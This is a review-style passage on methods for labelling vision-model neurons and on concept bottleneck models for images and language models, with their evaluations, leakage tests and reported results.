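Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, addressed the missing location information by masking images to highlight the regions that matter to a neuron. They also tested labels by generating pictures from them and counting how many activated the neuron as strongly as its top 0.1 percent of images. Only about one in a thousand ordinary images would do so, which puts even the lower figure from *SAND* far above chance. These are the three methods' results on ResNet-50:

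| New method | Measure | CLIP-Dissect | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | Average rating by crowd workers, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Linear Explanations | Correlation with real activity | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| SAND | Generated pictures that strongly activate the neuron | 15.7% | 23.2% |

### Reuse, comparison and citation

The clearest examples of CLIP-Dissect's reuse come from Weng's own group, which used it in Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models and in concept bottleneck sparse autoencoders. There is less evidence that other groups have reused it. The most likely case is *DISCOVER* (2023), which trains networks so that as few as 4 percent of the neurons are active for a given image, then describes the active ones using a vision-text model. This is the same kind of labelling, and the paper calls it "dissection", but that term goes back to Network Dissection, so it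 is weak evidence that *DISCOVER* drew on CLIP-Dissect.

FALCON, a 2023 method by Neha Kalibhat and colleagues, is even closer to CLIP-Dissect in design. It also uses CLIP to find words for a neuron's most activating images, but it crops the images and adds similar ones that don't activate the neuron. Bai and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, but as with CROWN and DeepPoly, that doesn't establish that one came from the other.

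One outside comparison of labelling methods is *CoSy*, a 2024 framework by Kopf and colleagues. It compares methods by the kind of text they produce and the measure they optimize. It scores a label by generating images from it and checking whether those images activate the neuron more than ordinary images do.

Researchers who study vision models increasingly label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent another model's internal activity with only a few active features at a time. CLIP-Dissect could label these features too, since it needs only one number per image, but *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relies on people inspecting the images that most activate each feature. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparse features into a CLIP model so that both words and images activate them.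 It can name a feature by finding which words in a 98,619-word vocabulary activate it most. This needs no separate labelling tool, but it would not work for a network that accepts only images.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) cites CLIP-Dissect. La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) cites SAND and belongs to the line of work that extends Network Dissection by combining concepts logically, as in "water or river".

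### Tests of the labels

Two studies by Weng's students tested how reliable such labels are. In one of them, *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) altered the probing images and checked whether the labels changed. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, but not CLIP-Dissect.

They first added random noise to the images, too faint to see. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changed 28.7 percent of MILAN's descriptions and 6.1 percent of Network Dissection's labels in a late layer of a scene classifier. Noise of 0.05 changed 41.8 and 17.6 percent. MILAN's figures are harder to interpret because its descriptions are free text. The team counted a description as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a cut-off, and a change from "containers" to "circular object" counted.

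Adversarial perturbations designed to change the explanation instead of the network's answer had a much larger effect. By altering fewer than 10 percent of the images, by at most 4/255 per pixel, Srivastava and colleagues changed Network Dissection's label for 96 percent of the neurons they tested in the same layer. They could also choose the new label for about half of them. In one case, they changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images. A company could do this to fool an auditor who relies on the company's own images to check a network for bias.

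CLIP-Dissect also ranks probing images by how strongly they activate the neuron, so it is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The percentages don't apply to CLIP-Dissect, because its matching step is different. The method needs no labels, so auditors have the practical advantage of being able to collect their own images.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined the measures researchers use to score labels. Suppose a neuron is active for cats and dogs but not for bears, monkeys or flamingos. Recall, the share of the neuron's active images that fit the label, is perfect for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron, is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow.

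The team turned these failures into two checks. One randomly removes half the images that count as matching a correct label, and the other randomly doubles their number. Either change makes the label worse, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, Network Dissection's overlap score, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall didn't fall for any neuron when the team doubled the matching images.

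Cosine similarity passed the checks even though it had been the worst way to choose labels in CLIP-Dissect. The results don't conflict, because the checks used true labels and CLIP-Dissect used CLIP's raw scores. WPMI, the family of formulas that includes SoftWPMI, passed with some settings and failed with others, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using it to evaluate labels.

These findings weaken much of the evidence for CLIP-Dissect's labels on hidden neurons. The human ratings of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect measure something close to recall, because people saw only images that activated the neuron. The two evaluators in the 2022 study could mark down a label that seemed too generic, but they couldn't see how many other images it would fit. SAND's test with generated pictures measures precision, which favours labels that are too narrow, as do CoSy's measures.

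The most reliable figure for hidden neurons is therefore the correlation of 0.19, so a CLIP-Dissect label only weakly predicts how active a neuron will be on a new image. The 95 percent result is still valid because the correct answers were known, but it applies only to neurons trained to represent a single class.

As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used a measure that passes both checks. Such a study would cost more, because people would also have to judge the many images that don't activate the neuron.

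## Interpretable models built by Weng's students

CLIP-Dissect assigns names to the neurons of an already trained network. Weng's students also built concept bottleneck models, for which they chose the names first and then trained neurons to match them. They began with image classifiers and later adapted the design to language models and sparse autoencoders.

### Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models

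Early concept bottleneck models needed people to label which concepts each training image showed. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed that step in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method needs only a trained image network, the training images and the names of the classes.

GPT-3 generates the concepts by listing each class's most important features, the things often seen near it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove long phrases, near-copies of a class name or another concept, and concepts that CLIP doesn't detect in the training images. The final ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts.

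The method then trains a layer with one neuron per concept, so that each neuron's activity matches CLIP's scores for its concept. This is CLIP-Dissect's comparison used as a training goal. SoftWPMI, the best formula for choosing labels, can't serve here because it isn't differentiable: it gives no slope to show which way to adjust the weights. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced it with a measure they called cos cubed:

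$$\mathrm{sim}(t_i, q_i) = \frac{\bar q_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_i^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_i^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar P_i^{\,3} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar q_i$ lists the neuron's activity on every training image and $\bar P_i$ lists CLIP's scores for concept $t_i$, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cubing each value makes strong responses count most, since a 3 becomes 27 while a 1 stays 1. Cos cubed labeled 87.4 percent of ResNet-50's final-layer neurons correctly, somewhat fewer than SoftWPMI but far more than plain cosine similarity.

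The final layer computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each class. A penalty during training sets most weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class. This layer is simple enough that a user can trace a mistake through it and sometimes correct it. One model classified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" was active. Setting that score to zero changed the answer to "strainer".

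In 2023 this became the first concept bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet. It classified 71.95 percent of the images correctly, compared with 76.13 percent for the original ResNet-50. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues have since reached 81.56 percent in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), though they started from a much stronger image network.

Oikarinen and colleagues expected the method to do worse on specialized data that CLIP handles poorly, such as medical images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by an outside group, adapts the approach to chest X-rays by replacing CLIP with a version trained on medical images. It keeps the generated concepts and most of the filters, but turns the similarity scores into yes-or-no labels instead of training with cos cubed.

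### Why random concepts can score well

A neuron trained to detect "a red head" may also pick up other clues to a bird's species. This is an example of information leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the answer beyond the concepts they are named after. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it among five major weaknesses of such models. In 2023, An Yan and colleagues found that a large enough set of randomly chosen concepts could come close to the accuracy of a carefully chosen set.

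A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image network passes on two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a concept layer with random weights computes

$$a = z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad b = 3z_1 - z_2$$

Someone could name $a$ "red head" and $b$ "long beak", although neither has anything to do with heads or beaks. The final layer can still recover both features, because $(a + 2b)/7 = z_1$ and $(3a - b)/7 = z_2$. It can then predict as accurately as it could without the concept layer.

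Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the network passes on $d$ features and the layer has $k$ random concepts. The best final layer can imitate any linear classifier on the original features, with weights $w$, to within an expected squared error of

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

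and exactly once $k$ reaches $d$. The constant $\lambda_{\max}$ reflects how widely the features vary. ResNet-50 passes on 2,048 features, so 4,505 random concepts would be more than enough. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Unmixing the features this way usually requires many concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing models at the same Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. They recommended a limit of five, which is also few enough for a person to check.

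### VLG-CBM

VLG-CBM also addresses a simpler fault in the Label-Free model, which included concepts that no image can show, such as "loud music". It builds on the same code and generates candidate concepts in the same way. It then uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that can look for anything described in words, to search each training image for the concepts proposed for that image's class. VLG-CBM drops any concept the detector never finds. The detections become yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer, which also trains on crops of the detected regions.

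Srivastava and colleagues compared the models at an average of five concepts per class. CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species:

| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-Free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |

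VLG-CBM did best in every comparison, and on ImageNet it came within 3 points of the original ResNet-50 despite using so few concepts. But the limit on concepts did little to prevent leakage on CUB with ResNet-18, where random concepts beat the Label-Free model by 15 points. That network had been trained on the same bird species, so its features probably separated the species well enough that a few random mixtures of those features could identify most birds.

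VLG-CBM can also leak class information through the way it labels its training images. The detector looks only for concepts proposed for the image's own class. If GPT-3 didn't list "red head" for a red-headed species, every picture of that species gets the label "no red head". The concept layer then learns partly from the class, not only from what is visible in the image.

### Outside tests of leakage

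*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares both systems with a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels. All the models used the same expert list of concepts. To measure leakage, the team started with the concepts that should reveal least about the answer and added the others one at a time. At each stage, they trained one simple classifier on the model's concept scores and another on the true concept labels. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. A score of 0 means no measured leakage, and 1 is the maximum.

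On CUB, VLG-CBM scored 0.02 and the Label-Free model 0.01, both better than the human-labeled model's 0.10. On CelebA, where the models predicted the gender label of a celebrity's photograph, VLG-CBM scored 0.92, the Label-Free model 0.53 and the human-labeled model 0.41. The detector's labels agreed closely with the experts' on birds (precision 0.97) but poorly on faces (0.56).

The NEC limit restricts how many scores the final layer uses, but these results show that it doesn't change what the scores contain. A face classifier could use only five concepts and still base its answer on information that their names don't describe.

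Tapli and colleagues criticized the structure of both systems. The concept layer and the final layer each compute weighted sums, and two such layers in a row are equivalent to a single one. The team trained a model of this kind with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, then with terms from Roman law. Both versions correctly classified more than 85 percent of images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

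Srivastava and colleagues had already proved that this could happen, and they used the NEC limit to address it. Tapli's team used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit, so their experiment doesn't test the NEC limit. Their remedy is to put a ReLU inside the concept layer so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. With the ReLU, random concepts lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60 percent. Guessing would give 1 percent, so the ReLU reduces leakage without eliminating it. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage in their models.

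The critics also used the group's work, since Tapli's team took its relevant concepts from the Label-Free model's lists. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tries to repair models trained like VLG-CBM by adding a small number of human annotations. This addresses the poor labels that Debole and colleagues found, but brings back some of the manual work that the Label-Free model had removed.

### Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models

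In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapted the design to text. They built one version that classifies text and another that generates it.

The classifier closely follows the Label-Free method. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a sentence-embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, replaces CLIP for scoring them. The concept layer sits on top of a language model such as RoBERTa and is trained with cos cubed, and a sparse final layer predicts the class.

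The new step is a correction that sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's. It raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points. With it, the classifier reached 98.06 percent on Yelp reviews, compared with 97.78 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, and 94.53 percent on AG News articles, where RoBERTa reached 95.08 percent.

Part of this gain may be leakage, because the correction uses the right answer to set the concept scores. If ChatGPT listed "amazing flavors" for positive reviews, a negative review that praised the food but complained about the price would get a zero for "amazing flavors" in training. The score would reflect the reviewer's verdict as well as the flavors.

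Crowd workers rated how well each concept matched the texts that most strongly activated its neuron. The ratings averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a baseline that combined two earlier methods. This test has the same weakness as the human ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels, because the workers saw only the most activating texts.

Sun and colleagues also removed the neuron for the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of those reviews as containing complaints about high prices, so the neuron mostly matched its label.

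Writing is harder to explain with concepts because no short list covers everything a model needs to choose its next word. So the writing version, built on Llama 3 8B, also has an ordinary layer beside the concept layer, and the final layer uses both. The danger is that the final layer will rely on the ordinary layer and ignore the concepts.

Sun and colleagues countered this with adversarial training. They train a small classifier to predict the concept from the ordinary layer's output, and they train that layer so that the classifier assigns every concept the same probability. If this works, information about the concept has to pass through the concept layer, where a user can control it. The 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes the system as an extension of earlier hybrid models that also put unnamed neurons beside named ones.

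In these experiments the concepts were simply the class labels of each dataset, such as "sport" and "business" for AG News. To test steering, the team set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to zero, let the model write without a prompt, and had a classifier judge whether the text fit the chosen concept. Perplexity measures how unexpected another language model finds the text, so lower is usually more fluent:

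| Texts | Concept detected correctly | Steering succeeded | Steering without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4% | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6% | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2% | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.4% | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |

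Adversarial training clearly made the concepts more effective for controlling the model's output. Sun and colleagues consider the fluency similar to the ordinary model's, noting that perplexity can reach about 500 when text breaks down. Still, perplexity nearly doubled on the Yelp reviews.

The team also trained a chatbot with two neurons that detect harmless and harmful requests and two that control the reply. It recognized toxic requests with 99.96 percent accuracy and followed the reply controls 91 percent of the time. Anyone who can change the control neurons can use them to produce toxic replies as well as prevent them.

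Outside researchers have begun to use the system as a baseline. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which places concept layers at several depths of a language model, compares its method with Sun's classifier on AG News. It presents the results as trade-offs between ways of constructing concepts and doesn't claim that any one is best overall.

Sun later worked on controlling language models without a concept layer. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, studied models that reason at length and often stop to check themselves with phrases such as "Wait". They averaged a model's internal activity at the start of these checking steps, subtracted the average for other steps, and used the difference to make checking more or less frequent. Less checking shortened one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 43.2 percent on grade-school math problems and lowered its accuracy by 0.08 points.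 On harder problems, the same setting shortened reasoning by 32.2 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.22 points. The models were also less certain of their next words just before they checked themselves, which suggests that uncertainty helps trigger the checking.

### Concept bottleneck sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds its own features, so it may miss the concepts a user cares about. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues combined a sparse autoencoder with a concept layer in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026. Four of the six researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

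The team first trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the internal activity of CLIP's image encoder. They then used CLIP-Dissect to give each feature two scores. The interpretability score is CLIP-Dissect's measure of how well the feature matches its best label. The steerability score measures how well the feature can control LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The team gave LLaVA a blank white image, forced the feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The score was higher when that word was closer in meaning to the CLIP-Dissect label. For example, forcing a feature labeled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher".

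Only 19 percent of the features were above average on both scores. The autoencoder also lacked 27 percent of the concepts in VLG-CBM's ImageNet list, although it was trained on ImageNet.

Kulkarni and colleagues added the two scores, kept the best 30,000 features and deleted the rest. They then trained new neurons for the concepts on VLG-CBM's list that the remaining features didn't cover. This training had three goals:

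- The new neurons had to help restore the information lost with the deleted features.
- Their activity had to match CLIP's scores for their concepts, as measured by cos cubed.
- The concepts had to remain detectable after the autoencoder rebuilt CLIP's activity, so that changing a neuron would change what a later model receives.

The reported gains of 32.1 percent in interpretability and 14.5 percent in steerability are relative improvements over the original autoencoder. Each is averaged over two measures and three systems (two versions of LLaVA and the image generator UnCLIP). The interpretability figure doesn't mean that 32.1 percent more features became interpretable.

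| Model steered | Gain in interpretability | Gain in steerability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-MORE | 29.0% | 14.0% reported; 7.0% from the scores |
| UnCLIP | 34.3% | 2.1% |

The steerability figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. LLaVA-MORE's two steering scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, gains of about 7.3 and 6.8 percent. Their average is 7.0 percent, and the reported 14.0 is their sum. With the correct average, the overall gain in steerability is about 12.2 percent.

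The interpretability gain depends heavily on the measure. CLIP-Dissect's score rose by 50 to 59 percent, but a separate measure of whether each feature responds to a single kind of thing rose by only 8 to 10 percent. Some of the larger gain comes from the team using CLIP-Dissect's score to decide which features to delete, though they used a larger CLIP model for the final evaluation than for training the new neurons.

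Deleting weak features also accounts for the whole steering gain on LLaVA-1.5. With all other neurons switched off, the average steering score was 0.198 for the original features, 0.263 for the ones the team kept and 0.231 for the new concept neurons. The new neurons were easier to interpret than the features the team kept, scoring 0.323 against 0.238. Their main benefit is that they let users add concepts the autoencoder didn't find.
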